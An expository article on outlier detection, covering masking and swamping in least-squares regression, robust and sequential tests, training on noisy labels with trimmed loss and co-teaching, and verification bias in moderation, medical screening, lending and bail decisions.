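*The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix* (Peña and Yohai, 1992) illustrates this with ten points. Eight good points, at x = 1 to 8, follow the line y = 1 + x with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The other two are at x = 12, where the true line has height 13. In one version of the data, one of these is a good point at exactly 13 and the other is an outlier at 7. The outlier pulls the least-squares line down to 10.8 at x = 12, which gives the good point a residual of 2.2, larger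 than that of any of the first eight points.

In another version, both distant points are outliers, at y = 19 and y = 20. The line rises to 17.8 at x = 12, and its slope is 1.59 instead of 1. The good point at x = 8 now has the largest residual, −2.4. The outlier at y = 19 has a residual of only 1.2, smaller than those of four good points, so masking and swamping occur in the same fit.

The algebra of least squares accounts for both. Write δⱼ for the gross error in point j, and hᵢⱼ for the weight that the observed value at point j has in the fitted value at point i. Apart from noise, the residual at point i is

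eᵢ = (1 − hᵢᵢ)δᵢ − Σ hᵢⱼδⱼ, with the sum taken over all other points j.

A good point has δᵢ = 0, so its residual comes entirely from the outliers and its own noise. At x = 8, each distant point has a weight of 0.19 and their errors add up to 13, which gives −2.5. Noise accounts for the small difference from −2.4. The outlier at 19 has an error of 6, which contributes 0.63 × 6 = 3.8, but its neighbour's error of 7 subtracts 0.37 × 7 = 2.6.

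Analysts often divide each residual by its standard error, because the line tends to pass closer to points with extreme predictor values. In this example, the outlier at 20 then has the largest value, 1.6, and the good point at x = 8 is next with 1.5, so a cut-off of two would flag neither.

Measures based on deleting single points fail for the same reason. Peña and Yohai also analyse an artificial data set of 75 points, including ten outliers and four good points with extreme predictor values. Cook's distance is large only for good points. Deleting a single outlier barely changes the fit because the other nine still influence it.

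### One-at-a-time tests and block tests

A one-at-a-time test examines the most extreme point, removes it if it is significant, and repeats on the remaining points. It is prone to masking because it compares that point with data that still include the other outliers. A block test examines the k most extreme points together and declares either all of them outliers or none. It is prone to swamping because one very extreme point can make the whole group significant.

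Al-Shiha and Yang (2001), in *A Multistage Test for Detecting Multiple Outliers in the Normal Case*, propose a statistic that allows a direct comparison. It applies to normal data with a known mean of zero:

L = (mean square of the k most extreme points) / (mean square of the other n − k points).

In simulated clean samples of 25 points, L exceeds 12.0 in 5% of samples for k = 1 and 11.2 in 5% for k = 2.

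Suppose a sample of 25 contains one outlier at 8, a good point at 2, and 23 other good points with a mean square of 0.9. The block test for two outliers gives L = ((64 + 4)/2)/0.9 = 38, far above the cut-off of 11.2, so it wrongly labels the good point an outlier too. The one-at-a-time test gives 62 for the point at 8 and removes it. It then gives 4.4 for the point at 2, well below the cut-off of 12.0, so it correctly stops there.

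With several outliers the comparison is reversed. For equal outliers among 25 points, with good points that have a mean square of 1, the cut-offs of Al-Shiha and Yang imply that the outliers must lie at least this far from zero for detection:

| Number of equal outliers | One-at-a-time test | Block test for two | Block test for the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | Virtually never detected | 4.6 | 3.3 |
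| 4 | Never detected | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | Never detected | Never detected | 3.5 |

The block test performs well throughout when k is the true number of outliers, but the analyst doesn't usually know that number. Masking returns if k is too small, as the third column shows, and the test may swamp good points if k is too large. Fieller adds that the most suspicious pair of points may not be part of the most suspicious trio, so changing k can change which points are suspected.

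A block test can pick the wrong points even when k, the number of outliers it tests for, is correct. Al-Shiha and Yang mention a block test from 1972 that ranks points by their distance from the mean of the full sample, and a later proof that it may pick the wrong points if the outliers all lie on one side. For example, suppose eight good points range from −2 to 2 and average 0, and there are outliers at 5 and 30. The overall mean is 3.5, which is 1.5 away from the outlier at 5 but 5.5 away from the good point at −2, so the test for two outliers picks 30 and −2.

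Al-Shiha and Yang's procedure combines the two approaches. It starts with a block test for a deliberately large k, removes only the most extreme point if the test is significant, and continues with k − 1. In the example, it would remove the outlier 8 and keep the good point 2.

### Why deleting and refitting is not enough

Refitting after each deletion can overcome masking if the outliers differ greatly in size, because removing the largest reduces the distortion that masks the next. Take 18 good points with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add outliers at 10 and 100. The point at 100 has a standardised distance of 4.2, so a cut-off of three removes it. After a refit, the point at 10 has a distance of 3.8, and the analyst removes it too. But if both outliers lie at 10, each has a distance of 2.8, and moving both to 100 raises this only to 2.9, so in either case the analyst deletes nothing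 and never refits.

Geodesists, who compute positions from many measurements, call their version of this loop iterative data snooping. They fit by least squares, divide each residual by its standard error, remove the measurement with the largest result if it exceeds a critical value, and refit. Each test compares two hypotheses, that no measurement contains a gross error and that exactly one does. If there are two gross errors, both hypotheses are false in the first round. Finding another outlier in the second round contradicts the assumption that justified the first deletion.

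The errors that remain shift the residuals of other measurements, which can make good measurements look bad even if the analyst knows the true precision of the instruments. If the analyst has to estimate that precision from the residuals, the errors also inflate the estimate, which makes every standardised residual smaller.

An early wrong deletion can then lead to more. In Peña and Yohai's example with outliers at 19 and 20, suppose an analyst deletes the point with the largest raw residual in each round and refits. The first deletion is the good point at x = 8. This removes some of the evidence against the tilted line, which moves closer to the outliers, and the good point at x = 7 now has the largest residual. The analyst deletes it, then the points at x = 6, 5 and 4. After five rounds, three good points and both outliers remain, and the slope is 1.65. Its error has grown from 0.59 to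 0.65, so the average loop gain was slightly above 1. The remaining points also lie closer to the line than the original ten did, so the fit looks better.

Similar mistakes occur in satellite navigation, where a receiver must discard faulty signals before it computes its position. In *Multiple Faults Isolation For Multi-Constellation GNSS Positioning through Incremental Expansion of Consistent Measurements*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that conventional methods that greedily delete measurements wrongly exclude healthy ones, which makes the computed position worse.

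One-at-a-time deletion can also remove too many points. Fieller notes that one can construct samples of any size in which a sequential test declares all but two points outliers. This happens if each point lies vastly further out than the one before and the critical value falls as the sample shrinks, so that the largest remaining point always stands out. A fixed cut-off of three standard deviations would stop the deletion at ten points, but only because no point in a sample of ten can exceed it.

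### Breakdown points

A breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make a procedure arbitrarily wrong. Applying this to outlier detection requires a definition of an outlier that doesn't depend on the procedure. In *The identification of multiple outliers*, Davies and Gather (1993) start from a model for the good data and define an outlier as a point in a region that a good observation would very rarely reach. Schultze and Pawlitschko apply this definition to lifetimes that follow an exponential distribution. They can set the region so that a clean sample has, for example, a 5% chance of containing any point in it. For 100 components that last one year on average, that region starts at 7.6 years.

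Two breakdown points follow from this definition:

- **Masking breakdown point:** the smallest share of outliers that can make the procedure miss an outlier however far away it lies.
- **Swamping breakdown point:** the smallest share of outliers that can make the procedure declare a good point an arbitrarily large outlier.

The limit derived above gives the three-standard-deviation rule a masking breakdown point of 10% in large samples. This is higher than the breakdown point of the mean, since a single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far. When outliers at a single point make up less than 10% of the sample, the rule may still miss them, but only up to the finite distances in the first table.

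A cut-off that rises with sample size lowers the masking breakdown point. Chauvenet's cut-off rises from 2.81 standard deviations for 100 measurements to 4.06 for 10,000, so the smallest share of outliers that can mask one another falls from 11.2% to 5.7%. If the cut-off is a multiple of the ordinary standard deviation, an analyst who wants few false positives in a large data set therefore has to accept more masking.

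Schultze and Pawlitschko prove a similar result for tests that look for outliers in exponential data one at a time, dividing the largest value by the sample mean. If k of N values lie at the same very distant point, the mean is about k/N times that value, so the ratio can't exceed N/k. At the 5% level, their formula gives a critical value of 7.4 for 100 lifetimes, so 14 equal outliers mask each other completely. For 1,000 lifetimes the critical value is 9.9, and 102 outliers are enough. The masking breakdown point of this test tends to zero as the sample grows. For a test that divides by a multiple of the median, the masking breakdown point is one half, because the median stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the values are outliers. The swamping breakdown point is at least one half for both tests, so in this worst-case sense the weakness of the mean-based test is masking.

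Davies and Gather showed that two families of methods reach the highest possible breakdown points. One measures distance with robust statistics such as the median. The other, outward testing, sets aside a group of suspects and then tests them from the least extreme outwards. Their closer analysis of the worst cases favours robust statistics.

A procedure that resists the worst case can still miss moderate outliers. Hadi and Simonoff's 1993 procedure starts from a central subset of the data and tests the nearest point outside the subset before enlarging it. Atkinson and Riani (2006), in *Distribution Theory and Simulations for Tests of Outliers in Regression*, cite a large comparison in which this procedure seldom detected small or moderate outliers and had an abnormally low rate of false alarms. They attribute this to cut-offs that treat the spread of the central subset as if it came from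 a full sample. As in the trimming loop, the spread of a central subset is too small, so the test needs cut-offs made for such subsets. With 100 clean data points and a subset of 50, the test statistic is typically about 1.8, while the procedure's 5% cut-off is about 3.5.

Even when the cut-off for each step is correct, the analyst has to calibrate the whole sequence, because the procedure makes many tests. Atkinson and Riani simulated 10,000 clean samples of 100 points, and in 55% of them the statistic crossed its 5% limit at least once during the second half of the steps.

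### A small cluster that may be real

Even a procedure with a perfect breakdown point can only establish that some points lie far from the rest, which often doesn't settle whether they belong in the data. In an invented example, a laboratory measures an enzyme in patients' blood and rescales the results so that 95% of them have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% have mean 6 and standard deviation 1. A faulty batch of reagent may have added 6 to those results, or those patients may have a genetic variant that raises their enzyme level.

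Under either explanation, the results have the density 0.95φ(x) + 0.05φ(x − 6), where φ is the standard normal density. Any given sample is therefore as probable under one explanation as under the other, so neither a better outlier test nor more results of the same kind can help decide between them. But the correct answer θ*, the mean for all patients, is 0 if the reagent was faulty and 0.3 if the variant is real. Repeated clipping at three standard deviations removes nearly the whole high group and returns a mean close to 0 in both cases.

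Whether the rule removes a group of values depends on the group's size and its distance from the rest of the data, and neither is evidence that the values are wrong. The smaller a real minority is, the more likely the rule is to remove it.

Peña and Yohai use real data from a star cluster in which four giant stars stand apart from the rest. Individually, the giants have Cook's distances between 0.06 and 0.41, but deleting all four together gives 41, so they mask each other strongly. The giants are real stars, but an astronomer who wants the relation between temperature and brightness among ordinary stars has good reason to leave them out, while one who wants to describe the whole cluster doesn't.

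Whether the high enzyme results are outliers depends on the definition. Davies and Gather's definition makes them outliers relative to the main normal distribution, whatever caused them. Fieller uses the word only for observations from a different population than the rest of the sample, so under his definition the answer depends on where the results came from. He also stresses that a test depends on the distribution it assumes for the good data. A value that is an outlier in a normal sample may be unremarkable if the population has heavier tails, and the analyst often has too few extreme values to tell which assumption is right. He notes that some investigations are done only to find the abnormal values.

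The laboratory needs information that isn't in the results. It could retest a random sample of the stored blood from the high group with a fresh batch of reagent. The new results will be about 6 lower if the old batch was at fault, and will stay high if the patients carry the variant.

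## Outlier procedures that separate the fit from the filter

The laboratory has to notice its unusual blood samples before it can retest them, and masking can hide them. Statisticians have developed several procedures that reduce the influence of outliers on the fit used to test them. Ideally, a procedure would retest all the data in every round, so that it could reverse wrong exclusions, and would test each point against a fit that the point did not affect. Most procedures do only part of this.

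### A start from the median

Suppose someone weighs an object 14 times and gets these results in grams:

9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4, 14.0, 14.2

The last two are errors. Ordinary sigma clipping starts from the mean and standard deviation of all 14 values. A robust start uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. To compute the MAD, the analyst takes each value's distance from the median, here 10.05, and finds the median of those distances, here 0.20. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes it an estimate of the standard deviation for normal data, here 0.30. With a cut-off of three, the two starts lead to different results:

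| First fit | Centre | Spread | Distance of 14.0, in spreads | Distance of 14.2, in spreads | Values removed | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 10.59 | 1.51 | 2.3 | 2.4 | None | 10.59 |
| Median and rescaled MAD | 10.05 | 0.30 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 and 14.2 | 10.00 |

If only one of the two errors were in the data, it would lie 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, and ordinary clipping would remove it. With both present, they mask each other, and clipping removes neither. The median and the MAD would be the same even if the errors were a thousand times larger.

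After the robust start, the analyst fits the ordinary mean and standard deviation to the 12 kept values and tests all 14 again. The standard deviation is now 0.24, and both errors lie more than 16 standard deviations from the mean, so the loop stops. The same rule applied to the same data therefore has two stable results, 10.59 and 10.00, and the start determines which one the analyst gets. Johansen and Nielsen proved that the influence of the start disappears, but their proof assumes data without outliers.

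The analyst returns to the mean because it is more precise. In large clean normal samples, the variance of the median is 57% higher.

This method assumes that more than half of the data are good. If eight of the 14 values were near 14, the median would be too, and the rule would remove the good values. The method also assumes that the good data are roughly normal. On clean exponential data, a cut-off of three rescaled MADs flags 5.9% of the values, compared with 0.27% on normal data. If more than half of the values are identical, as can happen with coarse rounding, the MAD is zero and the rule flags everything else.

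### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares fits a robust regression line by ignoring the largest residuals. The analyst chooses a number k and finds the line that minimizes the sum of the k smallest squared residuals. In principle, this means fitting a line to every set of k points and keeping the line with the smallest sum.

In Peña and Yohai's ten-point example, deleting the point with the largest residual in each round removed five good points and kept both outliers. Least trimmed squares with k = 8 selects the eight good points, whose squared residuals sum to roughly 0.06. The sum for any set of eight that includes an outlier is at least about 9. With k = 9, every set includes an outlier, so k must not exceed the number of good points.

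A lower k protects against more outliers but makes the estimate less precise. Johansen and Nielsen explain that the breakdown point is 1 − k/n, so it approaches one half as k falls towards half the sample. Their variance formula implies that, with k at half the sample, the estimate from clean normal data has about 14 times the variance of ordinary least squares. Analysts can avoid most of this loss of precision by using least trimmed squares only for the initial fit, then refitting to all points that pass the test.

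An exact search is usually impossible, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 75 points from 100. A common approximation, Fast LTS, starts from many small random subsets. It fits a line to each subset, selects the k points closest to that line, then repeats the fit and selection using those points. Each run is also a refit loop and can end at a bad solution, so the method relies on at least one run starting from clean points.

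### The forward search

The forward search begins with a very small subset and enlarges it one point at a time. In the version by Atkinson and Riani, the first subset has only as many points as the regression has coefficients. They fit 1,000 such subsets exactly and choose the one whose fit has roughly the smallest median squared residual over all the data. Each step then works as follows:

1. Fit the regression to the m points in the current subset.
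2. Compute the residuals of all n points, including those outside the subset.
3. Test the point outside the subset that is closest to the fit, allowing for the uncertainty of the fit at that point.
4. Form the next subset from the m + 1 points with the smallest residuals.

Because step 4 ranks all the points again, a point can leave the subset and return later. The tested point is outside the subset, so it did not contribute directly to the fit.

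With the 14 weighings, the test statistic for the nearest excluded value is 2.0 when the subset has 11 values. It jumps to 16.2 when the subset contains the 12 good values and the nearest excluded value is 14.0. If the search then adds 14.0 to the subset, the statistic for 14.2 is only 3.3, because the first error now inflates the spread. The analyst therefore has to look at the whole sequence, not only the last fit, which is ordinary least squares on all the data.

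Running this many tests produces false alarms. In about 20% of the clean simulated samples of 100 points described earlier, the statistic crossed its 1% limit at least once in the second half of the search. Requiring three consecutive crossings reduced this to 4.6%. These limits assume normal errors. The search also needs to start from a clean subset, and it fails if that subset comes from a large, compact group of bad points.

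### Removing first and deciding later

Rosner's generalised extreme studentized deviate (ESD) test, published in 1983, calculates all its test statistics before deciding which values are outliers. The analyst sets an upper limit k on the number of outliers, then finds the value furthest from the mean, records its distance in standard deviations as R₁, and removes it. The analyst then recomputes the mean and standard deviation and repeats these steps to get R₂ through Rₖ, whether or not any of these statistics is significant.

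Only then does the analyst compare each Rᵢ with a critical value λᵢ:

λᵢ = (n − i)t / √((n − i − 1 + t²)(n − i + 1)).

Here α is the significance level, and t is the value that a t-distributed variable with n − i − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/(2(n − i + 1)). The analyst finds the largest i for which Rᵢ exceeds λᵢ and declares the first i removed values outliers.

For the weighings with k = 3, the statistics are 2.40, 3.26 and 1.68, and the 5% critical values are 2.51, 2.46 and 2.41. The second statistic is significant, so both errors are outliers, even though the first statistic is not significant.

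*Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces all 54 values of Rosner's example. With a limit of ten outliers, the first three statistics are 3.118, 2.942 and 3.179, and their critical values are 3.158, 3.151 and 3.143. Only the third statistic exceeds its critical value, so the test finds three outliers. A one-at-a-time test would have stopped at the first step and found none. The generalized test would also have found none with a limit of two, which is why NIST recommends setting the limit a little high when in doubt.

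The ESD test doesn't fully separate the fit from the filter. Each statistic uses a mean and standard deviation that include the tested value, and the procedure never retests a removed value against a later fit. It works because it removes the outliers that cause masking before the decisive test.

The test also assumes that the data are normally distributed. NIST notes that a plot of Rosner's 54 values casts doubt on their normality, so the three "outliers" could belong to a distribution with a longer upper tail. *Rosner's Outlier Test*, software guidance from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, limits the test to samples of at least 25 and warns against excluding data based on a test alone.

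### Split-half fitting

Another way to stop a point from influencing its own test is to fit the model to data that excludes the point. In split-half fitting, which economists know as a form of impulse indicator saturation, the analyst splits the sample in half and fits the model to each half. The analyst then tests every point against the fit from the other half, refits the model to all the points that pass, and uses the new fit to retest the full sample.

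If both errors in the 14 weighings fall in the second half, the first half gives a mean near 10 and a standard deviation near 0.24. Both errors lie about 17 standard deviations from that mean, so this fit flags them. The contaminated fit from the second half has a mean of about 11.2 and a standard deviation of about 2, so it flags none of the good values in the first half, and the refit is correct.

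Suppose instead that each half contains one error and six good values, with the good values divided evenly. The half containing 14.0 has a mean of 10.57 and a standard deviation of 1.53, so 14.2 lies only 2.4 standard deviations from that mean. Tested against the other half, 14.0 lies 2.1 standard deviations away. Both errors pass, and the final mean is 10.59, the same as with ordinary clipping. Each error was tested against a fit that excluded it but included the other error. A useful test therefore needs a fit that excludes both the tested point and similar errors.

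A random split puts both errors in the same half 46% of the time. With five outliers in a large sample, all of them fall in one half only about one time in 16. Johansen and Nielsen write that the method works best when the analyst knows which part of the data is contaminated, for example because a measuring instrument changed partway through. Otherwise the analyst has to try many splits, as the econometric program Autometrics does. In large clean samples, the first refit after splitting is as precise as the one after an ordinary least-squares start, so the extra protection has little downside.

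### Trimmed loss minimisation for neural networks

Engineers face a similar problem when they train image classifiers on labels from crowd workers or web searches. A large neural network can memorise wrong labels, which then have a low loss. But early in training, networks usually fit correct labels better than wrong ones, because correctly labelled images of a class have more in common.

Iterative trimmed loss minimisation uses this difference. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, alternate between selecting a fixed fraction α of the training examples with the lowest current loss and retraining the network on them. Each round selects from the whole training set, so discarded examples can return. The objective generalises least trimmed squares, and the loop resembles a single run of Fast LTS.

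For linear regression, they prove that each round at least halves the distance from the true coefficients, apart from added noise terms, if the share of clean examples is high enough and α is smaller than that share. The loop gain is therefore at most 0.5 even if the corrupted outcomes are arbitrary. However, the noise terms don't vanish as the data set grows, so the estimate can remain wrong with any amount of data. If the data are a mixture of several regressions, the loop converges to one of them only if it starts close to that one.

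They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They corrupted 40% of the labels, giving all the mislabeled examples in a class the same wrong label. A network trained on everything reached 62.0% accuracy, the trimmed loop 81.0%, and a network trained only on the clean examples 90.1%. On a small subset of MNIST's handwritten digits with the same kind and share of label errors, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 74.3% after one round of trimming and to 85.0% after five, so the four later rounds provided more than half of the gain.

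In these experiments, Shen and Sanghavi knew the share of clean labels and set α five percentage points below it. Discarding too much can be worse than discarding nothing. With random errors in 70% of the MNIST labels, keeping 25% of the examples gave 84.5% accuracy, keeping 15% gave 68.0%, and keeping everything gave 80.9%.

The network's test of its own training examples is also biased. It has trained on the examples it kept in the last round, which lowers their loss, but not on the ones it discarded. A mislabelled example that is kept once can therefore be kept again, because the network has learned its wrong label. Shen and Sanghavi reduce this problem by restarting the network from random parameters in each round and stopping the early rounds before the network memorises much.

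Early stopping was especially important against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds watermarked images with a false label so that the network learns to give that label to anything with the watermark. In four such tests, networks trained the ordinary way gave the attacker's label to at least 96% of watermarked test images. Trimming with early stopping reduced this to 1.3% or less, but trimming performed poorly without it.

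### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (2018) tries to keep a network from confirming its own choices by having a second network choose its training examples. Han, Yao and colleagues train two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. For each small batch of data, both networks compute the loss of every example, and each updates on the low-loss examples that the other selected. The share discarded rises from zero to the noise rate, which they assume is known, over the first ten passes through the data. They reason that the two networks make different mistakes, and compare this to students finding errors more easily in a classmate's exam paper than in their own.

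The comparison with MentorNet is the most relevant, because the version they used has a single network that selects its own low-loss examples. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Single network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, each class confused with one other | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
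| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

The exchange helped most when wrong labels were concentrated in one other class. In the easiest setting, co-teaching was less accurate than a method that estimates how often each class is mislabelled as another, which reached 84.6%. Han and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee. The results also depend strongly on the discard rate. On MNIST with 45% concentrated errors, accuracy was 66.7% when the discard rate was half the noise rate, 87.6% when the two were equal, 97.9% at 1.25 times the noise rate, and 69.5% at 1.5 times.

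Co-teaching separates the fit from the filter less completely than split-half fitting does. Both networks draw on the same training set, so each may already have learned the wrong label it is helping to test. If an error is easy for both to learn, neither removes it. A later variant, co-teaching+, updates the networks only on examples where their predictions differ, to stop them from agreeing on wrong labels.

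Later tests support both the benefit of co-teaching and its need for a clean majority. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on seven medical data sets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. On tissue images in nine classes of similar size, with half the labels wrong, ordinary training ended at 56.5% accuracy and co-teaching at 86.5%. With 90% of the labels wrong, final accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training and 15.5% with co-teaching.

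### Rare examples with correct labels

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the network has not yet learned this kind of example. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators mislabelled about 40% of the images. Some correctly labelled dogs had losses as high as those of cats labelled as dogs, so a threshold high enough to keep those dogs also admits the cats. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) also reports that low-loss selection often discards clean examples.

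The usual measures can hide the damage to a rare class. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and that 20 of the 800 correctly labelled images belong to a rare class that the network has trouble classifying. The engineer discards the 200 images with the highest losses. These are all 20 rare images and 180 of the wrongly labelled ones. Of the 800 images kept, 97.5% have correct labels, and the filter has kept 97.5% of all correct labels. But the next network trains on no correct examples of the rare class, so the losses on the 20 rare images will probably stay high. Retesting every image doesn't help if nothing in the training data can teach the network that the discarded labels were correct.

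Ma and colleagues found that class imbalance affects how well example-selection methods perform, and they describe it as a persistent challenge in medical data.

Waiting until the network has learned the rare examples is risky, because it may have memorised wrong labels by then. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) found that loss separates clean from wrong labels well only early in training. Even so, *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes low-loss selection as widely adopted. It also notes that retesting every example takes a lot of computation on large data sets, because methods that select from the whole training set usually have to evaluate all of it before every pass.

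Pan and colleagues propose tracking the gap between the network's confidence in the given label and its confidence in each other class during training. If all the gaps tend to grow, they treat the label as probably correct. When a cat is labelled as a dog, confidence in "cat" rises slightly faster than confidence in "dog", so that gap shrinks. Adding this test to existing methods recovered correct examples that a loss threshold had rejected, and improved accuracy. They explain that similar, correctly labelled examples reinforce one another during training. A class with few examples gets less of that reinforcement, so their results on difficult examples may not carry over to rare ones.

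Ma and colleagues instead set a separate selection threshold for each class, as part of a method that improved results on data with real annotation errors. This can prevent a common class from determining the threshold for a rare one. But if most labels in a rare class are wrong, a more lenient threshold will also admit more errors.

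## Learning only from what was flagged

In the experiments on noisy labels, every training image had a label, even if it was wrong, but in most working filters the bulk of the items never get one. Moderators read only the messages that a model flagged, so their labels are one-sided, as are those from mail users who never check the spam folder.

Engineers who retrain on one-sided labels have to decide what to do with the unflagged items. They can label them all harmless (assumed-harmless training) or leave them out (reviewed-only training).

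### Two kinds of harmful message

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the harmful messages, 600 are kind A (such as familiar scams), and the filter catches 90% of them. The other 400 are kind B (such as threats in coded language), and it catches 10% of them. It also flags 420 harmless messages.

| | Harmful, kind A | Harmful, kind B | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
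| Flagged and reviewed | 540 | 40 | 420 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 360 | 98,580 |

Reviewers read the 1,000 flagged messages and find 580 harmful ones. The filter's true recall is 58%, but recall computed from the reviewed messages is 100%. Any filter that catches at least one harmful message would score 100% this way, because reviewers only know about the harm that the filter flagged.

Assumed-harmless training labels 99.6% of the next data set correctly, but it labels nine in ten harmful B messages as harmless. Suppose the next model can tell A, B and ordinary messages apart but can't detect differences within each group. It assigns A messages a 0.9 probability of being harmful and B messages a probability of 0.1. If it flags everything above 0.5, it catches all of A and none of B. Recall rises from 58% to 60%, so even an exact measurement of total recall would look like progress. In the following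 round, all 400 B messages are labeled harmless, the estimate for B falls to zero, and nothing inside the loop can raise it again.

The same labels do less damage if reviewers always read the 1,000 highest-scoring messages. B's score of 0.1 is still above the near-zero scores of ordinary messages, so reviewers would see all of A and B. But this works only if the model separates B from harmless messages. If 4,000 harmless messages look exactly like B, reviewers who have read all of A can read only 400 of the combined 4,400, and will find about 36 of the B messages.

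Under reviewed-only training, the next model trains on 1,000 correct labels, but B makes up 7% of the known harm instead of 40%. A flexible model may still recover, because all 40 B messages that reviewers saw were harmful. The model can learn to flag that kind, and the next round will then include many more examples.

Recovery is less likely if the engineers have to choose between models that do well on different kinds. Suppose they compare two candidates, and what each catches within a kind is unrelated to what the old filter caught:

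| Candidate | Share of A caught | Share of B caught | Recall on known harm | Recall on all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95% | 0% | 88% | 57% |
| Broad | 85% | 40% | 82% | 67% |

The engineers choose the narrow model because 93% of the known harm is kind A. No B messages reach the reviewers in the next round. If the engineers use only the newest data, a candidate's performance on B has no effect on its measured recall.

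Reviewed-only training also leaves the model with only 420 harmless examples, all of which the old filter had flagged. The next model may flag ordinary messages because it has never trained on any. Reviewers will see and label those mistakes, so a later refit can correct them. But nobody sees the B messages that the model misses. Jiang and colleagues proved a similar asymmetry.

### Verification bias in medical tests

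Doctors confirm many diagnoses with a reference test, such as a biopsy, but they order it mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. A study that counts only confirmed cases therefore leaves out most of the cases the screening test missed. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this verification bias in 1983.

In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The screening test has a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 80% and a specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) of 90%. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones. Among the verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%.

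The share of positive results that are correct is unbiased in this example, as is the share of negative results that are correct, because verification depended only on the test result. The correction by Begg and Greenes starts from those shares. If n₁ people test positive and n₀ negative, and the shares with the disease among the verified people in each group are P₁ and P₀, then

sensitivity = P₁n₁ / (P₁n₁ + P₀n₀).

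In the example, P₁n₁ is 80 and P₀n₀ is 20, which gives the true value of 80%.

Alonzo also applies the formula to a real study of 487 patients with chest pain. Doctors tested them with stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart under strain, and verified 62.5% of the positive results but only 6.9% of the negative ones. The correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%.

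The corrected figure may be too low. Of the 28 patients whose negative results were checked, 15 had heart disease, but doctors may have chosen those 28 because other signs were worrying. The unverified patients would then be healthier than the formula assumes. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues describe another study of this kind of test, in which referral depended on the patient's history as well as the test results, and note that the assumption behind such corrections can't be tested with the available data. If we assume nothing about the 409 unverified patients, Alonzo's figures allow any sensitivity between about 10% and 83%.

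*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Some researchers check negative results with a weaker reference test, which creates a different bias. In a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result got an X-ray, while those with a negative result were supposed to get a telephone call after seven to ten days. But 181 of the patients with negative results also had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct for the bias, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% the test needed. A moderation team has the same problem if it has trained reviewers check flagged messages but relies on user complaints for the rest.

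The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial came closer to checking everyone. It followed nearly 19,000 men who started with low levels of PSA, a protein in the blood used to screen for prostate cancer, and offered all of them a biopsy after seven years. *Getting It Right* reports that 24.4% of the placebo group had cancer, and that more than half of those men had had normal PSA tests and physical examinations throughout. Screening had missed these cancers, though some grow so slowly that finding them earlier might not have helped.

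### Loans, bail and card fraud

Reject inference is lenders' term for methods that infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed one that adds inferred labels for selected rejected applicants to the training data. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a credit model, and that correcting the model's evaluation is much more promising. One likely reason for the modest potential is that the inferred labels come from a model trained on accepted applicants, so they contain no new facts about rejected ones. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) argues that properly testing such a method requires actual repayment records for an unbiased sample of accepted and rejected applicants.

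Labels for cases that were not selected are expensive to obtain. A harmful message is harmful whether or not anyone reads it, so an auditor can label it later. But a bank can get a repayment record for a rejected applicant only by lending to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that exist only after acceptance.

Card fraud is an easier case. Investigators check the transactions that a model flags, but cardholders also dispute charges they don't recognise, so some missed frauds are correctly labelled weeks later. A bank loses those corrections if it labels unflagged transactions as legitimate too soon.

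Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017, and connects it to earlier work on verification bias. Bail is a standard example. A judge decides whom to release before trial, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Judges may also act on things the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that adjusting for every recorded feature doesn't remove the selection bias caused by such unrecorded factors.

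Disagreement between judges provides some of the missing information. If two judges receive similar cases and one releases more defendants, the outcomes of the extra releases show what might have happened to people whom the stricter judge jailed. But there are no such outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a model trained on observed outcomes can only extrapolate to these defendants, and may do so wrongly.

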